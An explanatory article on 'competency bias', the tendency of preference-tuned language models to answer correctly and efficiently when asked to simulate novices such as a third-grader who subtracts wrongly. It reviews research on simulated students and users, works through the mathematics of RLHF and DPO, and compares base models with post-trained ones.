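# Competency bias in preference-tuned language models: why they resist simulating novices and their mistakes

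## What competency bias is and why people want simulated novices

Competency bias is the tendency of language models trained as assistants to produce correct, efficient output even when someone instructs them to act as a beginner. People who build simulated students, programs meant to answer, err and learn as a real learner would, run into it most. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, give a typical case. Teachers and trainee teachers talked with Raphael, a simulated third-grader whose instructions say that he does not understand borrowing and subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column. He therefore works out 325 − 74 as 351 instead of 251. But when a teacher asked how many apples he would have if the teacher took 30 from 325, he gave the correct answer, "You would have 295 apples", although his method gives 315.

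Making the intended mistake did not require a deep understanding of children. The model's instructions included the faulty rule, which takes three small steps to apply.

### How developers make an assistant

In pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model. Its training text includes wrong homework, confused forum posts and broken code as well as textbooks, and the training rewards predicting a likely continuation whether or not it is true.

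Everything after that is post-training. Instruction tuning usually comes first. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from examples of requests paired with good replies. Preference tuning follows, with two main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of comparisons to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, without a reward model.

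Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program checks whether the final number matches the answer key or the code passes its tests. A wrong answer gets no reward, no matter how closely it resembles one a real twelve-year-old would give.

Persona prompting leaves all of that training in place. The user describes a person in the prompt and tells the model to answer as that person. For a reading test, Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told models that they were simulating a fifth-grader in Norway, asked them to answer "as a typical 10-11 year old student would", and added that the student "may not always answer correctly". All six models they tested this way scored close to perfect.

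### Who needs a convincing beginner

Raphael was built for training teachers. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that practice in real classrooms is scarce, brings liability and privacy risks, and exposes new teachers only to the pupils in the room. A simulated pupil is available at any hour, and nobody suffers from a bad lesson. But in the Raphael exercise the teacher is supposed to draw out how the child thinks, and a Raphael who answers 295 has no faulty thinking to draw out. Yuan and colleagues also describe the reverse, where real students learn by teaching a simulated one. Human experts can feign ignorance for this purpose, though it takes a lot of their time.

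Builders of automated tutors also want simulated novices. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) lists two uses, stress-testing a tutoring system and generating data to train one. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a training loop that rewards a tutor for guidance that moves the simulated student to the right answer. Competency bias would damage such a loop, because if the student reaches the right answer after any vague hint, the tutor is rewarded for giving vague hints.

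Exam boards must know each question's item difficulty, meaning how hard it is for real people. They normally estimate it from how many test-takers answer correctly, which is expensive. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions from the US medical licensing exam that had each been field-tested on over 300 medical students. A new question has no such record. Simulated candidates of varying ability could in principle supply one, but only if they failed the questions that people fail. In the same study, more than 90% of the models could solve about 70% of the third of the medical questions that humans found hardest.

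Software developers also want simulated novices, so they can test a product before real users arrive. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Human Learner Actions?* for a program that teaches the laws of planetary motion. Balog and Bakken are interested more broadly in simulated users for testing conversational assistants, which will look better than they are if they are tested only with users who understand everything.

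None of these wishes is new, but the difficulty has changed. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) reviews older systems, in which programmers tried to anticipate and catalogue every wrong rule a learner might follow. Those simulated students could make the mistakes programmers had written in, but could say very little else. A language model can already talk fluently about most subjects, and the difficulty now is getting it to make a novice's mistakes. Validation was weak even before language models were used. The same review cites a survey of simulated-learner studies from 2010 to 2019, almost half of which reported no formal validation.

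### The term and its predecessors

*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulated programming students, introduces the phrase "competency bias" and defines it as "the inherent tendency of preference-tuned models to produce correct solutions" when the prompt calls for a novice. The abstract includes efficiency as well as correctness, which matters because a simulated student can make an error and still recover from it far too fast. In the paper's tests, the plainly prompted model solved a Python physics exercise in all 50 runs, in about six steps.

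They cite three earlier works alongside the definition, each reporting something similar under another name. In the oldest, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai tried to rerun classic experiments with simulated participants. They gave a model the written record of an experiment up to the point where, say, a Ms. Olson responds, let the model complete it, and repeated this with other names. The largest model they used reproduced the human findings in three of the experiments, which concerned splitting money, judging confusing sentences and obeying an authority.

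The fourth went wrong because the simulated people were too accurate. It tested the wisdom of crowds, in which individual guesses vary widely but their median is close to the truth. When Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox, the middle half spanned 74 pounds and the median was off by nine pounds. Aher and colleagues asked their simulated crowds ten general-knowledge questions. With ChatGPT, GPT-4 and one slightly earlier model, the median answer was exactly right and the middle half of the answers did not vary. For example, most of the simulated people correctly gave the melting point of aluminium as 660 degrees Celsius.

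They called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and gave an anecdotal example. Asked for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is, GPT-4 wrote about a girl who correctly calculates that driving 238,900 miles at 60 miles an hour would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

Mannekote and colleagues borrowed the term "competency bias" in a footnote. In their planetary program, simulated learners with the lowest geometry rating, 1 out of 10, made useful measurements about 80% of the time, though the designers had expected them to measure at random. Six of the program's ten possible measurements count as useful, so random choices would already be useful 60% of the time, which makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. Li and colleagues have much more data, from over 20 models on four sets of exam questions. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy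 by less than 1%.

Together, these works are good evidence that the behaviour exists, but much weaker evidence that preference tuning causes it. Aher and colleagues suggested that "alignment" procedures, meaning post-training, might be the cause, because earlier GPT models did not seem to show the distortion. But their models differed in size as well as in training. Wang and colleagues ran six assistant models and no base model, so their results cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from that of instruction tuning, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, or simply the amount of knowledge in a large model. The definition says "preference-tuned" because people have observed the behaviour in models of that kind, but whether the tuning causes it is an empirical question.

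Other terms are also used, though they are not quite synonyms. Yuan and colleagues use "competence paradox" to describe a predicament more than a behaviour, in which a broadly capable model is asked to act as a partly ignorant learner but cannot unlearn what it has learned. Balog and Bakken's "superhuman bias" applies to simulated users of every kind, and their evidence is a whole simulated class clustered at the top of the scale. "Curse of knowledge" is originally a psychological term for people's difficulty in judging how something looks to those who don't know it. Li and colleagues extend it to models that keep answering correctly when prompted to act as weak students. Xu and colleagues also mention "over-knowledge", a term from a 2026 paper by Fukuhara and Domingue on simulated students.

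Their own term, "competence leakage", is the narrowest because it applies only when the model has been assigned a profile. It covers both knowledge leakage, as with the 295 apples, and metacognition leakage, in which a simulated learner is aware of an error that its profile rules out noticing. Raphael showed the second kind when he remarked that his mistake was probably to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column.

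The word "bias" implies a direction, and there is some evidence for one. Of the violations that Xu and colleagues classified in the subtraction task, 67% were knowledge leakage and 12% were metacognition leakage. A few departures from Raphael's profile went downwards instead. Asked to take 70 from 120, he once said "I don't know", although his method should have led him to answer 150 confidently. Xu and colleagues chose only transcripts with at least one violation, so we can learn from these shares which way the errors lean, but little about how common they are.

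### Too few errors, the wrong errors, the wrong process

A simulated novice can fail in three ways, and a cure for one may leave the others untouched.

The most obvious failure is that simulated novices make too few errors. For example, a simulated crowd knows the melting point of aluminium, and a simulated fifth-grade class gets near-perfect reading scores. Researchers can measure this simply by comparing the simulated novices' accuracy with that of real people.

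A model can also make about as many errors as a real student but different kinds of errors. If a developer tells the model to miss three questions in ten, its score may look right even though its mistakes are unlike those a student would make. *StudentSim* cites work that found simulated students differ from real ones in both how often they solve a problem and what type of error they make.

Whether an error is the right one to simulate depends on its cause. A child with a misconception, meaning a stable wrong rule, might always subtract the smaller digit from the larger. That child answers 351 to 325 − 74 every time, and answers 315 to 325 − 30. A slip is a lapse by someone who knows the method. A child who borrows correctly but forgets once to reduce the hundreds digit also answers 351 to the first problem, but then gets the second one right. Random noise follows no rule, so the answer to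 325 − 74 might be 408 on one attempt and 277 on the next.

So a teacher or researcher needs a series of related problems, because they cannot tell from a single wrong answer which of these produced it. Older statistical models of learning account for part of this. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which estimates from a student's answers whether they have mastered a skill, includes a "slip" probability for wrong answers despite mastery and a "guess" probability for right answers without it. Yuan and colleagues set a stricter standard for simulated students, who should apply their assigned misconception consistently wherever it is relevant and otherwise perform at their supposed level, without using expert shortcuts or answering at random. By that standard, a simulated Raphael fails whether he writes 408 or 251.

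The third failure is in the process, so checking only final answers will miss it. Real beginners write some code, run it, misread the error message, change the wrong line and get the same error again. Wang and colleagues' plainly prompted model never went from writing code to debugging it. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) object that evaluations usually look at problem-solving accuracy and overlook learners' fragmented, imperfect reasoning. They compared GPT-4.1's reasoning with 630 remarks that students made while thinking aloud over chemistry problems. Teachers seem to notice the difference too. In research that *StudentSim* cites, instructors found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language.

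## How preference tuning moves probability from errors to correct answers

Wang and colleagues attribute competency bias to preference tuning. They write that persona prompting fails because preference-tuned models are "fundamentally optimized for outcome quality, not process fidelity". They do not derive this claim, but the standard mathematics of preference tuning shows how the bias could arise if the reward favours correct answers even when the prompt asks the model to simulate a novice.

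### From comparisons to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, describes the usual comparison data. Each record holds a prompt and two answers sampled from an instruction-tuned model, one preferred and one rejected.

To turn these records into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person picking answer A over answer B depends on the two scores:

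P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, people pick each one half the time. If one answer scores one unit higher, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it scores two units higher, they pick it 88% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference in score between answers to the same prompt affects the tuning. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, note that this kind of training does not constrain any shift in score shared by all the answers to a prompt. So a reward model could score every answer lower whenever a prompt mentions a struggling third-grader, and the tuning would come out the same. The result depends on whether 251 scores higher than 351 under that prompt as the answer to 325 − 74.

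### The objective and its optimum

RLHF then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally the instruction-tuned model that preference tuning started from. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

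This objective has an exact solution. For each answer y to a given prompt,

tuned probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer starts from its old probability, which is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For any two answers Z cancels, so tuning multiplies the odds between them by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. No answer drops to zero unless it started there.

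DPO reaches the same optimum by a different method. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the reward, expressing it in terms of the tuned and reference probabilities, and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z cancels again. Developers can minimise the resulting loss directly on the comparison data. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight.

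### A worked example

Suppose the prompt describes a third-grader like Raphael and asks for 325 − 74. The reference model gives the correct answer, 251, 40% of the time. It gives 351, the answer that the misconception produces, 45% of the time, and other wrong answers 15% of the time. Suppose also that the correct answer earns one more unit of reward than any wrong answer, so raters would pick it over a wrong one 73% of the time.

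With β at 0.5, tuning multiplies the correct answer's probability by exp(2), or about 7.4. That turns 0.40 into 2.96, while the errors stay at 0.45 and 0.15. Dividing by the total, 3.56, gives the correct answer a probability of 83%. With β at 0.25, the factor is exp(4), or about 55, and the probability is 97%.

| Answer to 325 − 74 | Reference model | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Tuned, β = 0.25 | Reward favours 351, β = 0.5 |
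|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 (correct) | 40% | 83.1% | 97.3% | 10.3% |
| 351 (misconception) | 45% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 85.8% |
| Other errors | 15% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 3.9% |

Tuning turns a fairly mild preference among raters into near-certainty in the model. The raters favored the correct answer by odds of about 2.7 to 1, and at β = 0.25 tuning multiplies the model's odds by 2.7 four times, a factor of roughly 50.

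The values of β here are illustrative, but developers have a reason to keep the penalty weak. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β for two seven-billion-parameter models and found that weakening the penalty generally improved their scores on a chat benchmark, up to a point.

Tuning makes errors rare, but the two kinds stay in a ratio of 3 to 1 because they earn the same reward. Someone who collected only the tuned model's mistakes would find the same mixture as before and might conclude that the simulation was sound, even though a simulated class of thirty would now make about one mistake in total.

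This equal treatment of errors is an assumption that raters might not share. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) trained models on comparisons in which both answers were wrong but one was less wrong. If raters or a reward model judged subtraction errors by how close they were to the correct answer, 250 would score above 351, even though a child with this misconception would write 351. If the other errors received half a unit more reward than the misconception, with β at 0.25, the ratio would go from 3 to 1 in favour of the misconception to about 2.5 to 1 against it. A small difference in reward could therefore change which errors the model makes as well as how many.

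### Does the reward ignore the persona?

The formula raises the probability of whichever answer earns more reward, whether or not it is correct. In the last column of the table, the extra unit of reward goes to 351, and the misconception rises to 86% while the correct answer falls to 10%. Some researchers now train on rewards of roughly this sort. The training tasks in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) include simulating students' mistakes in school mathematics. So the derivation explains competency bias only if ordinary rewards favour the correct answer regardless of the persona.

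Developers generally want models to favour correct answers. Rafailov and colleagues open their paper with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. They say a model should be aware of it but should not assert it in half of its answers. They also want a coding assistant to understand common programming mistakes but still write code like the best in its training data, even if such code is rare there. This is sensible for an assistant, but a simulated student needs to make the common mistakes.

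Researchers who audit reward models assume the same standard. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) defines an unbiased reward model as one that ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, whether or not the answer expresses doubt. In a small demonstration in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored answers to a question about the capital of Italy. It scored "Rome" alone highest, and adding a false detail lowered the score.

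None of this involved a persona, however. A rater who reads an instruction to play a confused child might well pick the convincing mistake, and a reward model trained on enough such choices could learn to do the same. The prompt does affect a reward model's scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that scores fall when they pair a response with the wrong prompt. Fein and colleagues found a case in which the prompt shifts the reward towards errors. They took questions that a reward model could judge correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. Across five reward models, the answer that agreed with the user then scored highest between 24% and 63% of the time.

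The obvious test is to give a reward model a prompt that asks for a novice's answer, along with one correct answer and one deliberate, in-character error, and see which scores higher. No such test seems to have been published.

The closest evidence comes from role play. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, gave reward models a character profile, a dialogue and two candidate replies, one of which human annotators had judged better. The best general-purpose reward model matched the annotators' choice on about 71% of pairs, and two scored slightly below chance. A reward model they trained on role play reached 88%, so the weakness seems to lie largely in the usual training data. But they kept a pair only if the better reply was no worse on any of their criteria, including correctness. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a reward model can rank a wrong answer above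 a correct one when the wrong answer suits the character.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested style instead. They wrote four answers to each question, differing in qualities such as formality and technicality, and then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ranked the suitable answer above an unsuitable one in 70% of pairs, and ranked it first among all four 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But Zhou and Li removed source prompts that contained explicit personas, and checked that the answers to mathematics and coding questions were correct.

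Language models used as judges also struggle when a stated criterion goes against their usual choice. *Omni-Reward* (2025) first recorded which response each model chose without any criterion, then supplied one. On items where the criterion called for the other response, accuracy was 26% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both fairly old models.

These results make it plausible that correct answers keep an advantage under a novice prompt, because reward models often fail to adjust to what a particular prompt asks for. Nobody has measured how large the advantage is. It could be much smaller than for an ordinary question, or even negative for some reward models.

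### What else reward models favour

Features other than correctness also raise a response's score, and several of them make a simulated novice less convincing. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with those of people.

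The reward models chose the version with lists or similar structure 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features tested, their choice went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The disagreement rate exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% for structure, which people also liked.

Part of the cause is the comparison data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training examples and found that when only one response in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one response contained jargon, they had chosen it only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models still favoured jargon far more than people do.

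Ten-year-olds rarely write in numbered lists or use technical terms unprompted. If these biases carry over into the language model, a simulated child may sound like an expert even when it gives the wrong answer. This could explain why instructors complain that simulated students' language is too sophisticated, although nobody has traced the problem to reward models.

Reward models now favour longer answers less consistently. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, along with incorrect answers. An older model favoured wordiness, as earlier research would suggest. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, penalised wordiness and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

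All five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated without hedging. Real students often hedge, so this bias also pushes tuned models away from simulating novices realistically. But it would not hurt the simulation of a character like Raphael, who is supposed to be confident in his faulty method.

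### When a program checks the answer

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the reward model with a rule. In the standard version described in *ICPO* (2026), the rule gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If developers keep the KL penalty, the same optimum applies, and the correct answer's odds rise by a factor of exp(1/β).

Here the premise about personas is true by construction, because 351 gets no reward under any prompt. A developer could instead make the reward depend on the prompt. *ICPO* does this for another purpose, rewarding the model for asking for clarification or hedging when a question is missing information.

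A rule also avoids some of the biases of a learned reward model. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a Microsoft model trained for mathematics and similar problems, gives this as a reason for using a rule. Its rule scores correct answers between 0.5 and 1, with lower scores for very long ones, and also penalises repetition and bad formatting.

Some developers drop the KL penalty. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, report this of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective preserves the reference model's errors, and the optimum puts all the probability on correct answers. The number of errors that remain then depends on when training stops and how well it optimizes the objective.

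Rewarding correctness does not automatically produce efficiency, the other half of competency bias. *RLPF* (2026) includes a coding model trained only on whether its programs were correct. It produced correct, runnable programs 50% of the time, but more than a third of those ran no faster than a baseline program. When the researchers also rewarded speed, about 85% of the correct programs ran faster than the baseline. A program's running time differs from the number of steps a simulated student takes to finish an exercise, but the result suggests that rewarding correctness does not fully explain the six-step solutions Wang and colleagues saw. Perhaps penalties on length or the tidy worked examples used in instruction tuning also contributed.

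### Narrower outputs

In the worked example, the reference model gives three kinds of answer, while the tuned model almost always gives the same kind. Kirk and colleagues found a similar narrowing in practice in 2023, when models trained with RLHF gave less varied output than models that had only had supervised fine-tuning (usually instruction tuning). According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, the loss of variety appeared both among repeated answers to one prompt and across different prompts.

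Karouzos and colleagues then tracked the loss of diversity through each training stage of Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of models, Think, learned from the written reasoning of two other models, while another, Instruct, learned from a broader mixture of data.

| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
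|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4% | −5% |

Preference tuning therefore caused little of the loss of variety in the Think models, but a good deal of it in the other line. Karouzos and colleagues think the training data explains this difference, since instruction tuning left the Think models with so little variety that DPO could hardly remove more. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

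Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, the part that matters most for simulating novices. To separate this part from the rest, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On a set of short Python problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from errors disappearing. But on a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained.

School mathematics problems show the shift towards correct answers most clearly. The base model solved 56% of them on the first attempt and the finished Think model solved 93%, but every model solved at least 94% within 16 attempts. The base model could already produce the correct answers, and training made them more probable. The formula describes this kind of reweighting, but the Think model had already reached 92% after instruction tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards.

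On story prompts, the answers became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. A measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A simulated class of thirty children could therefore all give the same answer in different words.

### From the formula to a real training run

If the premise about rewards holds, a tuned model should make fewer errors than its reference model when both are given the same novice prompt. The relative frequencies of errors that receive the same reward should stay about the same.

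The derivation predicts that personas still affect a tuned model's answers. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 70% of the time without a persona and 40% of the time as a novice, and a correct answer earns one more unit of reward than an error in both cases. At β = 0.25, tuning raises these accuracies to 99% and 97%. The persona changes the odds of a correct answer by the same factor as before, but the gap in accuracy shrinks from 30 percentage points to two because both accuracies are now close to 100%. On questions that the tuned model often gets wrong, the persona should still have a visible effect. Li and colleagues found that asking for a weak student typically changed accuracy by less than 1%, and this compression cannot explain that result for a model whose ordinary accuracy was well short of perfect. Either the reference model hardly responded to the persona, or the reward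 penalised errors more heavily when the prompt asked for them, which seems unlikely.

Real training may also end up far from the optimum. The formula describes where training would finish with unlimited data and a model that could represent any set of probabilities. It also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. If novice prompts are rare in the comparison data, the model's answers to them will change mostly as a side effect of training on other prompts, which the formula does not cover. Such side effects can be substantial. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tuning models only on comparisons between wrong answers changed up to 7% of their answers from wrong to correct.

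The Bradley-Terry model simplifies human preferences. It assumes that people's relative preference between two answers does not depend on what other answers are available, and *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that human preferences for text violate this assumption. It also gives each answer a single score for all raters. If a quarter of raters prefer the child's mistake and the rest prefer the right answer, the score reflects only the balance between them, and tuning with a small β then removes most of the mistake's probability.

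Finally, the derivation starts from the instruction-tuned model and takes the 40% as given. We can't use it to determine whether the base model would have simulated a novice better, or how much of the change came from the examples of good replies used in instruction tuning. Researchers have to test the same model before and after each stage to find out.

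## Whether post-training is the cause

Researchers have compared many base models with their post-trained versions, and the base models usually predict human behaviour better. The differences are often small, though, and few of the comparisons involve novices solving problems. Base models also seem to have trouble simulating ignorance, so post-training is probably only part of the cause.

### Suppressed errors or entangled knowledge

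One explanation is that base models can already produce human errors and post-training suppresses them. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe how a base model could simulate people without any instruction to do so. Its training text comes from a huge number of writers, so in effect it infers who is writing and continues as that kind of person would. The probability of a continuation is a weighted sum:

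P(continuation | text so far) = Σ over writers of P(writer | text so far) × P(continuation | writer, text so far)

Suppose that, judging from the top of a worksheet, there is a 60% chance that the writer is a child with Raphael's misconception. Such a child writes 351 for 325 − 74 90% of the time, and other writers do so 5% of the time. An ideal base model would then give 351 a probability of 56%. If the next line is 351, the chance the writer has the misconception rises to 96%, and the model should give an 87% probability to the same kind of mistake on the next problem.

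Kang and colleagues argue that post-training largely fixes the voice a model writes in, so that it continues any text as a helpful assistant would. Kang's dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026), puts the suppression explanation more strongly, attributing much of the reported failure of simulated users to the practice of asking assistants to role-play rather than to language models in general.

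Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the competence paradox to what they call "prior-knowledge entanglement". They argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge shapes its reasoning even when it is told to simulate a novice. Much of that knowledge comes from the textbooks and encyclopedias used in pretraining, so a base model should have the same difficulty.

They argue this but do not test it. Human experts can't unknow things either, yet they can feign ignorance. A teacher who knows how to borrow can still write 351, as a novice would. So knowledge alone doesn't explain competency bias. The model must also fail to keep that knowledge out of its answer.

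The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions.

| | If post-training suppresses errors | If knowledge is entangled |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | They make novices' errors at realistic rates, given suitable text to continue | They also answer too well |
| Newer models | The gap between base and post-trained versions grows as post-training gets heavier | Base models become worse at simulating novices as they learn more |
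| Further training | Training on human data brings the errors back | The model learns to write errors, but its knowledge still shows on related problems |

### Predicting people in psychology experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of behavioural experiments. Each record is a plain-text transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. In one experiment, participants had to press one key for real English compounds, such as "seaplane", and another for made-up ones, such as "bunkpunk".

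Binz and colleagues gave the models transcripts of the experiments and recorded the probability that each model assigned to what the person actually did next. They averaged the negative logarithm of that probability over responses from participants they had set aside for testing, so a lower score means better predictions. A response given a probability of 50% scores 0.69. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, equivalent to giving every response a probability of about 21%. A model improves its score as much by predicting people's mistakes as by predicting their correct answers.

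Binz and colleagues tested three families of openly available models, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. The base model beat its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. The researchers measured the gap in each experiment as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and then averaged the results across experiments.

| Type of post-training | Average loss in fit to people (Cohen's d) |
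|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Vision | 0.07 |

Even a d of 0.2 is usually considered small. If the scores formed two bell curves 0.11 standard deviations apart, a randomly chosen score from the post-trained model would be worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. But a very consistent loss can still produce a small d, because some responses are much harder than others for any model to predict, which widens the spread of scores.

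These figures don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Models sold as instruction-tuned have usually been preference-tuned too, and each comparison is with the base model rather than the previous training stage. The loss from vision training is also weak evidence that rewards for correctness don't cause all the damage, since learning to process images has no obvious connection with those rewards. Perhaps any further training moves a model somewhat away from human text.

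The gap for instruction-tuned versions has grown with each Qwen generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations. Both trends fit the suppression explanation. A simple version of the entanglement explanation predicts that base models get worse at this as they learn more, which did not happen here.

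However, these tasks seldom require a model to ignore something it knows. Participants chose between gambles, learned which of two options paid out more, judged moral dilemmas or named colours. The tasks closest to novice problem solving are logic problems, word puzzles and spotting phishing emails. None of the listed experiments involves learning to subtract or debugging a first program. Psych-201 is therefore good evidence that post-training moves models away from human behaviour in general, but only indirect evidence about novices' errors. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training for correct reasoning overwrites the shortcuts people use. This explanation would also apply to novices.

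Post-training changed which response the models rated most likely, rather than merely making them more certain of the same predictions. If it had only made them more certain, their top response would have stayed the same, and they would have guessed people's choices at least as accurately as before. Binz and colleagues checked this on the experiments with a fixed set of choices, and accuracy fell. In the previous section's worked example, tuning likewise moves the most likely answer from 351 to 251.

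They also tested whether describing the participant improves prediction. They put a short interview before the transcript, giving whatever they knew of the person's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02 for both base and instruction-tuned models. It remained negligible even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

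This result suggests that a description such as "aged nine, struggles with maths" may not be enough to make a model simulate a particular nine-year-old. But the test makes it hard for a description to help, because the transcript already includes the participant's responses from earlier in the session, which may reveal most of what the description would add. The models were also predicting a person's next response, which is different from writing answers in character.

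### Where post-trained models predict people better

Post-training makes predictions of what people will do worse in some settings, but not all. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games, such as bargaining over money. After dropping pairs that gave unusable answers or predicted poorly, they found that the base model's probabilities correlated better with the human choices in 213 of 235 comparisons.

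In games played only once, the post-trained model won 57 of 71 comparisons, and in choices between simple lotteries it won 62 of 90. The same reversal appeared within repeated bargaining games, where post-trained models won the first-round comparisons 61 to 32 but lost those for later rounds 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues think that post-trained models predict what people ought to do. For one-shot games, they compared predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Human choices followed it fairly closely (a correlation of 0.62), and the post-trained models' predictions followed it more closely than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28). Once players can react to earlier betrayals and favours, they depart further from what game theory prescribes, and post-trained models predict them badly.

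A novice also departs from the textbook, so by analogy post-training should do the most harm when a model simulates one. Instructions didn't help much in the games. When the prompt asked for a naive player, the base models still won by 104 to 5, about the same as with the ordinary prompt.

The mixed results are also evidence that post-training does not simply damage the model's knowledge of people, because such damage should make the model worse at every task. Shapira and colleagues infer that the model keeps this knowledge and that training changes which behaviour it expresses. Their inference supports suppression as the explanation, though they acknowledge that they cannot rule out every other mechanism.

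An older study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), found that tuning could add human-like errors to models. It tested three biases known from human experiments. One is the certainty effect, in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. Another is belief bias, in which people accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. An example is "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent."

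The bias score is the change in how often a model picks the target answer when the question includes the feature that triggers the bias. On the certainty effect, the original GPT-3 scored 0.00 and two tuned successors scored 0.24 and 0.67. On one of the two measures of belief bias, GPT-3 scored 0.04 and the successors scored 0.55 and 0.65. Tuned versions of two other models showed similar increases on these biases. Results for a third bias were mixed.

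If these results are right, post-training can introduce some human errors while it removes others. But Itzhak and colleagues scored base models by comparing the probabilities of a few set answers, and tuned models by reading the answers they wrote. A base model that hardly responds to the question would score near zero too, without being any more rational. The models they tested are also old, and Binz and colleagues cite later work in which human-like biases seen in early models disappeared from newer models with more extensive post-training.

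### Simulated users in conversation

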